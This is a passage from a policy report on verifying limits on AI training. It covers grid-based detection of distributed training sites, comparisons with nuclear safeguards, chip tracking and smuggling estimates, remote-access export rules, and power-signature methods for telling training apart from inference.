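A limit on memory is more practical. Two of the four configurations in the table use chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, so they can hold larger models. Rahman estimates that a limit of 1,280 gigabytes per unregistered site would raise the cost of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run by about half. The draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) now includes such a limit.

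### How large have distributed runs become?

The runs developers have disclosed are much smaller than those in most of these scenarios. Rahman describes Covenant-72B as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type and puts it at 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, half the size of the table's first row. An average of 17 sites contributed to each round. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100e by Parshall's conversion, so even these sites would be slightly too large to go unregistered. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) compared it to something people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

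Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, tested whether each site needs room for the whole model. They divided a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages and trained it for 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the run reached 63 percent of a data center's efficiency. The run used only about a twentieth as much computation as Covenant-72B's training.

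Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, divided among single A100 chips in five American data centers. It trained at about 65 percent of the speed of a normal cluster. The developers stopped after two days to save money, when the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of words), a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. The test suggests that memory may not limit model size forever, but the run was too short to show whether the finished model would be any good.

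### An island on its own meter

Parshall's study covers islands of 16 to 2,048 chips. The smallest draw about 26 kilowatts each, though the total could range from 21 to 34 kilowatts depending on cooling needs. That much power would be obvious on an ordinary home's meter, and the island would probably also need a second air conditioner running all winter.

On a business's meter, the amount of electricity would be unremarkable. About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. What would stand out is how steady the use is, which engineers express as the load factor:

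load factor = average power ÷ peak power

A shop that averages 50 kilowatts and peaks at 100 during opening hours has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical for a business. A site used for training around the clock has a load factor close to 1. Running it only half the time would make it look more ordinary, but would also halve the computation. Utilities can calculate the load factor from readings taken every 15 minutes or every hour, which about 85 percent of American commercial meters can record.

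Parshall examined 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts and found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. The study concludes that utilities could almost always identify an island on its own meter, though they would also flag some innocent customers. If the national share were the same, about 7,000 of the 943,000 buildings would need checking. That is manageable in the United States, where the workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. But the 796 buildings are mostly universities and other public buildings, so the national share could be quite different.

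### Looking for islands from further up the grid

Power reaches customers through feeders, the lines that leave a local substation. The United States has about 200,000 of them, and each has three wires that share the load. A 16-chip island would account for about 1 percent of the peak load on one wire of a typical feeder. Most feeders already have a measuring device where they leave the substation, so a utility might notice an island switching on.

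Parshall tested this with recordings from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) campus. The meters were easily precise enough, but other equipment caused sudden changes of 30 to 53 kilowatts about once a day, enough to hide the island's 26-kilowatt jump. At night, the jump was seven to eight times the usual fluctuation. At a second site, where power use fluctuated more, the jump was hidden even at night.

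Utilities can remove much of this background with an energy balance:

unexplained load = power entering a line − power recorded by the meters below it − expected losses

At Caltech, this reduced the fluctuation enough that a 26-kilowatt jump was five to seven times as large, even during the day. However, an energy balance only detects electricity that no meter records. If an island pays for its power, its electricity use appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out, whether the island has its own meter or shares a larger customer's.

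Training also produces a pulse in power use, because all the chips in an island work hard and then slow down together at every step. In one recorded job, the power of 16 chips rose and fell by about 2.4 kilowatts every ten seconds. When Parshall added this pulse to one wire in the Caltech recordings, software found it in nearly every hour, but it mostly missed the pulse when the load was evenly balanced across all three wires. One false alarm a day on each feeder would add up to six million a month nationally, so the pulse is better suited to checking a suspicious building than to searching the country.

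### An island behind a larger customer's meter

None of these methods reliably detects an island that draws its power through the meter of a much larger business. Parshall assumes that this host business must use at least five times as much power as the island. A 16-chip island would then need a host that uses at least 128 kilowatts on average, and about 235,000 American sites use that much. Inspectors would have to visit some of these sites at random.

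The number of visits depends on how many islands the run needs. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the formula is:

visits = possible hosts × (1 − 0.05<sup>1 ÷ number of islands</sup>)

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs 131 islands of 16 chips to finish in two years. The part in brackets is then about 0.023, so inspectors have to visit 2.3 percent of the 235,000 sites, or about 5,300 sites over the two years. The table gives the visits needed per year, with the number of islands in brackets. It assumes connections of one gigabit per second and enough memory at each island to hold the model.

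| Size of run (FLOP) | 16-chip islands | 128-chip islands | 2,048-chip islands | Inspectors don't know the island size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 24,112 (13) | 8,239 (2) | 329 (1) | 39,966 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 2,649 (131) | 1,627 (18) | 329 (1) | 6,748 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 267 (1,313) | 181 (174) | 77 (12) | 804 |

Bigger runs are easier to catch because they need more islands, and inspectors only have to find one. Using larger islands reduces the number needed but doesn't help the developer much, because fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power to hide 2,048 chips. Inspection is weakest against a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on small islands, which could require more visits than OSHA makes in a year.

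Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator, but their estimates of how many islands a large run needs differ. Under the memory limit, Parshall estimates 298 islands for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, while Rahman's cheapest configuration, with a connection a tenth as fast, needs 4,706. The lower number is the more cautious basis for planning inspections, since fewer islands are harder to find.

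Two other assumptions make the table too optimistic. The first is that inspectors always recognise an island when they visit its host. If they recognised only half, they would need twice as many visits for a run with many islands. The second is that utilities detect every island whose host uses less than five times as much power as the island. A simple test, which flags customers whose monthly use rises by at least a fifth and stays up for six months, missed 17 to 26 percent of such islands. These smaller hosts are so numerous that the misses would roughly double the number of sites to search. With both corrections, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 16-chip islands would require about 10,600 visits a year instead of 2,649.

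The 95 percent target is a political choice. In theory, a developer who weighs the odds will cheat if the chance of being caught is less than the gain divided by the gain plus the penalty. A 95 percent chance of detection therefore deters a developer whose gain from the model is up to 19 times the penalty. Raising the chance to 99 percent takes about 1.4 times as many visits.

Finding one island might not end the run, because newer training methods can continue when a site drops out. Rahman recommends that inspectors use evidence from the first site to identify others and then visit them together. The people who install and repair the equipment could also reveal the run. Parshall expects each 16-chip island to need a technician about once a year, so one or two people could maintain 130 of them, but electricians and internet providers might also notice an unusual installation.

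### Stolen power in British Columbia

Utilities have already found thousands of hidden loads of about this size. In British Columbia, Canada, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s, or 1.6 percent of what the utility BC Hydro sold. Parshall estimates from police records of seized lamps that lighting used 20 to 32 kilowatts at each site. That estimate suggests there were 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or as few as 1,200 if fans and cooling also used a lot of power. Before it had smart meters, BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year.

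The utility then installed smart meters, analysed their readings, and compared them with measurements at more than 9,000 points on its network. It says the program cut theft by more than 80 percent, although an opposition politician disputed its figures. Most of the early reduction came from the customer meters and from analysis at local transformers. The energy balance on feeders can't account for much of the reduction, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro only began connecting the necessary devices in October 2014.

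The utility looked for the growers because they were stealing electricity. It would have no reason to look for an island that paid its bills unless a regulator required it to.

Governments have had less success against illegal cryptocurrency mining, which resembles AI training more closely. Iran seized 240,000 mining machines in three years, but an official estimated that 700,000 were still running and using about 2,000 megawatts. China banned mining in 2021, yet researchers at Cambridge attributed 22 percent of the Bitcoin network's computing capacity to the country that September. Both governments wanted to stop the miners and had access to their own grid data. Inspectors looking for a distributed training run have an easier task in one respect. Most miners are unconnected, but the run's sites belong to a single operation, so finding one may lead to the rest.

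### Where grid monitoring stops working

Parshall's numbers apply to the United States. The count of commercial buildings comes from a 2018 survey, and the counts of the largest industrial hosts are partly modelled. A country with fewer smart meters, or with more factories that run day and night, would be harder to search.

Parshall also leaves off-grid islands for later research. An island with its own generator would not appear in a utility's records, but large industrial plants that generate their own electricity leave other evidence, such as monthly generation reports, production statistics and emissions data.

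Privacy law could restrict access to the readings. American courts protect homes more strongly than businesses against searches, and officials can obtain administrative warrants to inspect commercial premises. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with high electricity use, which led to a lawsuit. By 2023 it was flagging anyone who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip island uses.

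The method's most serious limit is that it depends on honest data. Parshall mainly has in mind a well-funded private developer in a country whose government wants to catch it. A government running its own covert program could alter the readings, omit some meters or keep inspectors out of some buildings. Foreign inspectors would then need their own instruments on the feeders and the right to visit the hosts. Without that access, they would have to rely on satellites, purchase records and informers, as they do when looking for centrifuges.

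### Power for a model and power for a bomb

Parshall's largest example, the run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, needs about 20,000 H100s to finish within two years, the study's target time for detecting it. That figure assumes 40 percent utilisation at 8-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, the chips are half as fast, so the developer would need 40,000. With cooling, the 20,000 chips draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes.

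The training run needs 560 to 1,100 times as much power as enriching uranium for one bomb a year, which takes 30 to 57 kilowatts. Over two years, it would use about 570 gigawatt-hours, enough to enrich uranium for more than a thousand bombs. Dividing the run among small sites hardly changes the total, but it greatly reduces the power a utility can measure at any one of them.

| Activity | Sites | Power at each site | Total power |
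|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium for one bomb a year | 1 | 30–57 kilowatts | 30–57 kilowatts |
| Training with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in one data center | 1 | 32,000 kilowatts | 32,000 kilowatts |
| The same run on 2,048-chip islands | 12 | 3,300 kilowatts | 40,000 kilowatts |
| The same run on 16-chip islands | 1,313 | 26 kilowatts | 34,000 kilowatts |

In a single building, the run would give off more heat than a reactor that makes plutonium for one bomb a year. It would also be well above the minimum size that satellites can detect if nobody hides it. Only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries, smelters and steel mills, use enough power to hide the run's consumption within their own, and inspectors could visit every one.

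When the run is split across 16-chip sites, by contrast, no single meter shows its total power use. British Columbia's cannabis growers together stole an average of 97 megawatts, three times the power of the whole training run, yet the utility failed to catch most of them each year until it had better meters.

A state needs only one centrifuge plant to make enough fuel for a bomb a year, but it would need 1,313 small islands for the training run. If it hid a plant with the same power demand as an island among the same 235,000 hosts, inspectors choosing sites at random would need about 112,000 visits a year for a 95 percent chance of finding it within two years, by Parshall's formula. They would need only 267 visits a year for the same chance of finding at least one of the islands. If better training methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 13 islands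 would be enough, and inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year.

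## Do purchases betray hidden AI chips as they betrayed centrifuge parts?

Purchases gave outsiders their first lead on North Korea's centrifuges and helped expose Libya's. Purchase records could also show that a large number of AI chips has gone missing, but they are less likely to show where the chips are. They reveal little about a state that makes its own chips or rents computing capacity abroad. Investigators would still need purchase records, because satellites miss small sites and a government can falsify its own electricity data.

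### What a centrifuge program has to buy

The main part of a centrifuge is the rotor, a thin-walled tube that spins so fast its wall moves faster than sound. A rotor made of ordinary steel would burst at that speed, so designers use strong aluminium, carbon fibre or maraging steel, an alloy about four times as strong as the steel in buildings. The motor needs alternating current at a much higher frequency than the grid's 50 or 60 hertz, which requires a frequency converter. The rotor must spin in a vacuum, because air would slow and heat it, so the plant needs vacuum pumps. It also needs valves and pressure gauges that uranium hexafluoride doesn't corrode.

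Exporting countries watch for orders of these goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and now has 48 member governments, keeps two lists. The first covers goods made specially for nuclear work, such as finished rotors. The group added the second in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's program, to cover dual-use goods, which also have ordinary customers. The second list sets technical limits and includes, for example, maraging steel that can reach a strength of 1,950 megapascals and frequency converters that run at 600 hertz or more.

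A single order for dual-use goods is weak evidence, because aerospace companies also buy maraging steel and chip factories use the same kind of pressure gauge as enrichment plants. In 2016, an American court sentenced a Chinese man to nine years in prison for helping to send more than a thousand of these gauges to Iran. Analysts look for several such goods going to connected buyers, or for goods whose dimensions suggest their intended use. In April 2003, officials stopped a shipment of 22 tonnes of German aluminium tubes on its way to North Korea. The tubes matched the dimensions of the outer casing of a European centrifuge, whereas the tubes Iraq had tried to buy were a better fit for rockets.

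### The Khan network

A.Q. Khan knew what to buy because he had worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a company that helped develop European centrifuges. He took designs and supplier names back to Pakistan, whose agents then bought equipment across Europe. When Britain restricted exports of frequency converters in the late 1970s, the agents ordered components in North America so Pakistan could assemble the converters itself.

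Khan later used his contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered 10,000 machines, each with roughly a hundred parts, and Khan's associates divided the manufacturing among several countries. Many of the metal parts came from a workshop in Malaysia, whose staff reportedly believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The parts went through Dubai and then onto the BBC China, the German-owned ship that officials diverted to Italy in October 2003. The officials had sources inside the network but still missed one container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004.

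Investigators can now also search for such networks without an informer. *Signals in the Noise*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a two-year project in which NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), both American non-profits, used machine learning to search public trade data. A test on more than four million records produced 50 new leads. The US government put at least ten of the companies and other entities the project identified on an export control list. Front companies evidently leave traces in ordinary trade records, but nobody knows what share of illegal nuclear trade this method would find.

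Purchases reveal less once a state learns to make the parts itself. Iran replaced the maraging steel rotor in one of Khan's designs with carbon fibre. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, interfered with frequency converters from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. In 2013, the researchers Joshua Pollack and R. Scott Kemp concluded from North Korean publications and news reports that the country could probably make the most important centrifuge parts at home. Kemp has also argued that many states could build simple centrifuges with ordinary tools and little foreign help. Purchases are therefore most useful for detecting a program in its early years.

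### A supply chain with few suppliers

Centrifuge builders can choose among many suppliers of metal and machinery, but the most advanced AI chips all depend on a few companies. Chip factories, or fabs, use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced fabs need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory.

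In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should focus on tracking chips rather than searching for data centers. They expect that a state that already has the chips could hide them in clusters of 5,000, with each cluster drawing about 6 megawatts, and combine the clusters through distributed training. A search for data centers would also turn up too many innocent ones, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of data center power in 2024. Some of those buildings run classified government networks, which a state would be reluctant to open to foreigners. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 fabs. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction as a backup.

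*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a scheme for tracking advanced chips from the fab onward. Each chip would have a unique identity number, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a registry. Inspectors could then count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

A chip could also help verify its location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond would mean the chip was at most 150 kilometers from the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method depends on a secret key inside each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

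A chip registry would avoid the measurement errors of nuclear accountancy, because inspectors can count chips one by one. Inspectors would need proof that owners had destroyed the chips they reported as scrapped. The remaining uncertainty would come mostly from chips sold before the registry existed.

### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate the size of this older stock. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips without a known owner.

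That does not mean anyone is hiding a million chips, since many probably belong to ordinary companies that have never published what they own. Some of the 15.7 million could also be hard to find, because we can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

Small errors matter because the total is so large. One percent of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips. If these were as fast as H100s, they would be ten times as many as Parshall's largest training run needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a related argument against tracking only new chips and letting the old ones become a shrinking share of the total. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't fall when factories make more.

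Chips wear out, however. The commentary on the treaty's website, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, puts their typical life at only a few years. It therefore recommends stricter limits on selling chipmaking equipment than on selling chips, because a country with its own fabs could leave the treaty and keep producing chips. Unlike plutonium hidden in the 1990s, which would still be usable in a bomb, chips of that age would be useless for training today.

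### Could a state build a chip factory in secret?

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They cite no evidence for this, but public information about the industry supports them. A leading fab costs around $20 billion. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, and ASML knows who bought each one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* adds that a fab needs many engineers and technicians whose skills take years to learn. A secret fab would have to recruit these people from a small industry where others might notice their absence.

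China is the main test of this judgement, since it has the strongest reasons to build its own supply. McGuire (2025) told a US House committee that China trailed the leaders in both advanced chips and the equipment to make them. But it already produces AI chips in quantity without EUV machines. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI processors. SMIC relies on older lithography machines, many of them from ASML. *The Lithography Loophole*, from the American Enterprise Institute, warns that further imports could let Huawei make nearly frontier-level chips at scale. It recommends that ASML stop servicing some of the machines already in China, which would be useful only if Chinese fabs still need that help.

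News reports have described several secret Chinese chip projects. In August 2023, an American trade association warned that Huawei was building secret fabs across China, according to a Reuters story that Nenni (2023) reposted as *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns*. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which filled nearly a whole factory floor and had not yet produced a working chip. In May 2026, Chinese state television showed a previously secret Huawei research laboratory in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei's secret chip lab on national TV* (2026). These cases suggest that China can keep research secret for a while, but they are not evidence that it could hide a factory producing frontier chips. If it had hidden one successfully, we would not necessarily know.

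A state with a declared fab could more easily divert some of its output. A wafer holds about 63 processors the size of an H100, so the 20,000 needed for Parshall's largest run would take about 320 wafers, or 640 if half the processors were faulty. Chips a third as fast as an H100 would require about three times as many wafers, still only a few percent of the tens of thousands that a large fab processes each month. No purchase abroad would reveal the diversion, so inspectors would have to count wafers and finished chips at the fab.

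They would also have to know which buildings belong to a fab. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings connected by a bridge with an overhead track that carries wafers between them. The buildings work as a single fab, but American sanctions applied to only one of them.

Memory deliveries would provide a second check. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could compare deliveries with the number of processors a fab reported, much as they compare an enrichment plant's uranium hexafluoride supplies with its output. The check would be weaker if the state could make enough of the memory itself.

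### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The best evidence on whether purchases reveal hidden chips comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 33 times what Parshall's largest run needs.

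Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them. The first starts with diversion, the point at which chips leave legal trade. Researchers collected 12 cases from indictments and news investigations, involving about 282,000 H100e. Two of those cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total.

In the larger case, American prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing capacity to other businesses. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Nuclear accountants would call the gap of about 50,000 chips "material unaccounted for". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none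 of the missing chips reached China.

The researchers then adjusted the total for allegations that are false or exaggerated and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The researchers' median assumption is that about 25 percent of smuggling has come to light. If every allegation were true, the 282,000 H100e alleged would imply a total of 1.1 million. After discounting doubtful cases, their median estimate is 530,000.

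The second estimate starts from resale inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one sells a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer.

| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
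| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two methods roughly agree, although they share some cases. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's range.

The 25 percent figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based it on detection rates for other offences, about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud, rather than measuring it. The range around it is also very wide, at 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote.

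The figure is a share of all smuggled chips, not the chance of catching any particular smuggler, so one huge case can raise it while dozens of small dealers go unnoticed. If a program needed ten separate shipments, each with an independent 25 percent chance of discovery, all ten would get through only about 6 percent of the time. But real shipments often share a supplier and a front company, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

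Detection can also come late. Prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million reached China through the Supermicro scheme in April and May 2025. They charged three men in March 2026, about ten months later, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). American officials had blocked shipments to the front company well before the charges, so they knew more than the public did. But a delay of ten months can be longer than a training run. Parshall's largest run would take about two years on 20,000 H100s but only about five months on 100,000.

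### Smugglers and treaty violators

These smugglers were evading American export controls, whereas a state breaking a treaty would be hiding chips from inspectors. Selling the restricted chips is legal in China, so dealers had little reason to hide from customers or journalists there. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined official procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. Many of the chips were part of large orders for other equipment. A government running a covert program could keep such contracts secret and forbid open sales, so half of Epoch AI's evidence might disappear.

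Other differences would help inspectors. The smugglers faced no international registry of chips, and nobody had the right to inspect Chinese data centers. Their chips also went to many unconnected buyers. A covert training run would need one organisation to collect and install thousands of chips, which would give more people a chance to notice. It is therefore hard to say whether the detection rate under a treaty would be higher or lower than 25 percent.

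The smuggling does show that export controls alone could not keep large numbers of chips out of a country that wanted them. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding 20,000 chips would weigh about 330 tonnes and fit into a few dozen shipping containers. A major port handles thousands of containers a day, so customs officers would have little chance of finding the right ones without a tip like the one in the BBC China case.

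### What Nvidia knows about its customers

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips. It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centers and cloud companies, and that "the challenge of knowing your end users is a real problem" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia says it has complied with the export rules, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

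The hearing also showed how a physical check can raise suspicion when sales records don't. Huang said Nvidia began to suspect Megaspeed when it refused to let visiting staff inspect servers still in their boxes (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel then stopped shipments to the company, but by then it had received a great many chips.

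Nvidia has since introduced Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help verify the identity and location of chips after they leave its direct customers. Jensen Huang warned that some customers and countries might not accept it. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer can also use chips without importing them, by paying for remote access to a data center in another country. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Epoch AI leaves such use out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed it at the time.

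A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to GPUs. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing capacity to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Data centers that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

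The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For H100s, that works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

With cooling, 760 H100s need about 1.2 megawatts, far below what satellites can reliably detect. The rule also adds together the capacity of data centers that are linked to work as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run among them. It requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on.

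The rule depends on suppliers and data center operators finding out who their customers really are. A chip registry would be little help with that, because it could correctly show that a Malaysian company owns the chips and keeps them in a declared building while a developer in another country uses them. Investigators would have to trace payments and company ownership instead, and they would need the host country's cooperation.

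Renting chips abroad carries a risk for a covert program, because foreign staff run the equipment and a foreign government can inspect it or switch it off. But the developer's own country doesn't have to import the chips or house them. The state can also download the trained model as a file, whereas it would have to bring home any uranium it paid a foreign plant to enrich.

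## Can outsiders tell what chips are computing or where model weights are?

Inspectors with their own meter on a data center's power supply could probably tell whether its chips were training a model or answering users' questions. It would be much harder to tell which model the chips were training, and no measurement can locate every copy of the finished weights. Satellite images and purchase records can help inspectors find chips, but the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. A treaty that limits training therefore needs some way to check the computation itself.

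### What remains after a training run

Inspectors can swipe dust from an enrichment plant years after it operated and learn from the isotopes what the plant produced. Chips keep no comparable record of a training run. Afterward, they look the same as chips that ran weather forecasts, and their working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The run produces logs and saved copies of the partly trained model, but the operator controls these and can delete them. Inspectors therefore have to measure the computation as it happens, or make the operator keep records for them to check later.

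Outsiders can learn little about a model's origin from its weights alone. File size shows how many parameters the model has, but not how much data the developer used to train it, so two models with files of the same size may have required very different amounts of computation to train.

A large model is still a small object. Arcee Trinity Large, whose weights anyone can download, has 400 billion parameters, according to Singh, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. At two bytes per parameter, that is 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a fast data center connection takes about a minute:

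800 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 64 seconds

Storing a 400-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter would shrink its file to 200 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression makes it easier to steal weights from a data center.

A stocktaking may reveal that enriched uranium has been stolen, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. A state could therefore obtain a frontier model without building the large training cluster that satellites might detect. To run an 800-gigabyte model, it would need only enough chips to hold the weights in memory, such as ten H100s, though serving millions of users would take many more.

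Thieves may not need to break into a network to steal model weights. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point out that more than 90 percent of public data centers rent space to several companies under one roof. A neighbouring tenant or maintenance contractor could plant a listening device or replace a component. In January 2025, the United States issued a rule restricting where companies could store weights, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead.

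### The rhythm of training

Training causes a regular pulse in a large data center's power use, just as it does in a small island's. The pulse repeats about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating, which takes more power, and exchanging results. During inference, when chips answer users' questions, requests vary in length and arrive at different times, so power use fluctuates irregularly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which the synchronised peaks of training left about 3 percent of the equipment's rated power unused, compared with about 21 percent for inference.

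Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software to find this beat with a single meter on a whole data center. The beat drifts, because one slow chip delays all the others, so a test for a fixed frequency soon loses it. Their software divides the readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

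score = average strength of the oscillation along the path − penalty for changes of frequency

A high score means a strong beat has persisted and its frequency has changed only slowly. Sonar operators and astronomers searching for gravitational waves use the same technique.

In simulated five-minute recordings, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to disguise, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a large training run. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent of runs with a steady beat but only 23 percent when the beat drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, which is far too fast for ordinary smart meters, so inspectors would have to install their own.

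There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a 1 percent error rate would cause about three false alarms a day at each site. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive periods. The combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Across the 96 data centers in Epoch AI's catalogue, that rate would produce about one false alarm a week.

They also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise the beat. Seven never hid training in more than about a quarter of the five-minute periods. The eighth, in its strongest form, hid it in 73 percent, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 percent more computation.

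All of these detection rates come from simulations, because companies do not publish detailed power measurements from whole data centers. Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of how inference uses power. Other repetitive computing can also produce a beat, so a beat does not prove that a site is training a model. Some data centers may install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid, which could hide the beat unless inspectors put a meter between the batteries and the chips. If a site is allowed to train small models, the beat does not show whether the current one is larger than allowed.

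In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings with 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use when the chip updated the weights.

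Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked specifically for the weight update raised that rate to at least 98 percent. Nobody has shown that the method works across different types of chip, and it requires inspectors to attach and guard probes inside the data center.

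### When training consists mostly of inference

Developers now improve many models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores its answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Most of the work in this kind of training can be inference, which here means generating the answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this step took about half the training time in its own tests and more than 90 percent in some earlier ones. Developers generate these answers with the same software they use to serve customers.

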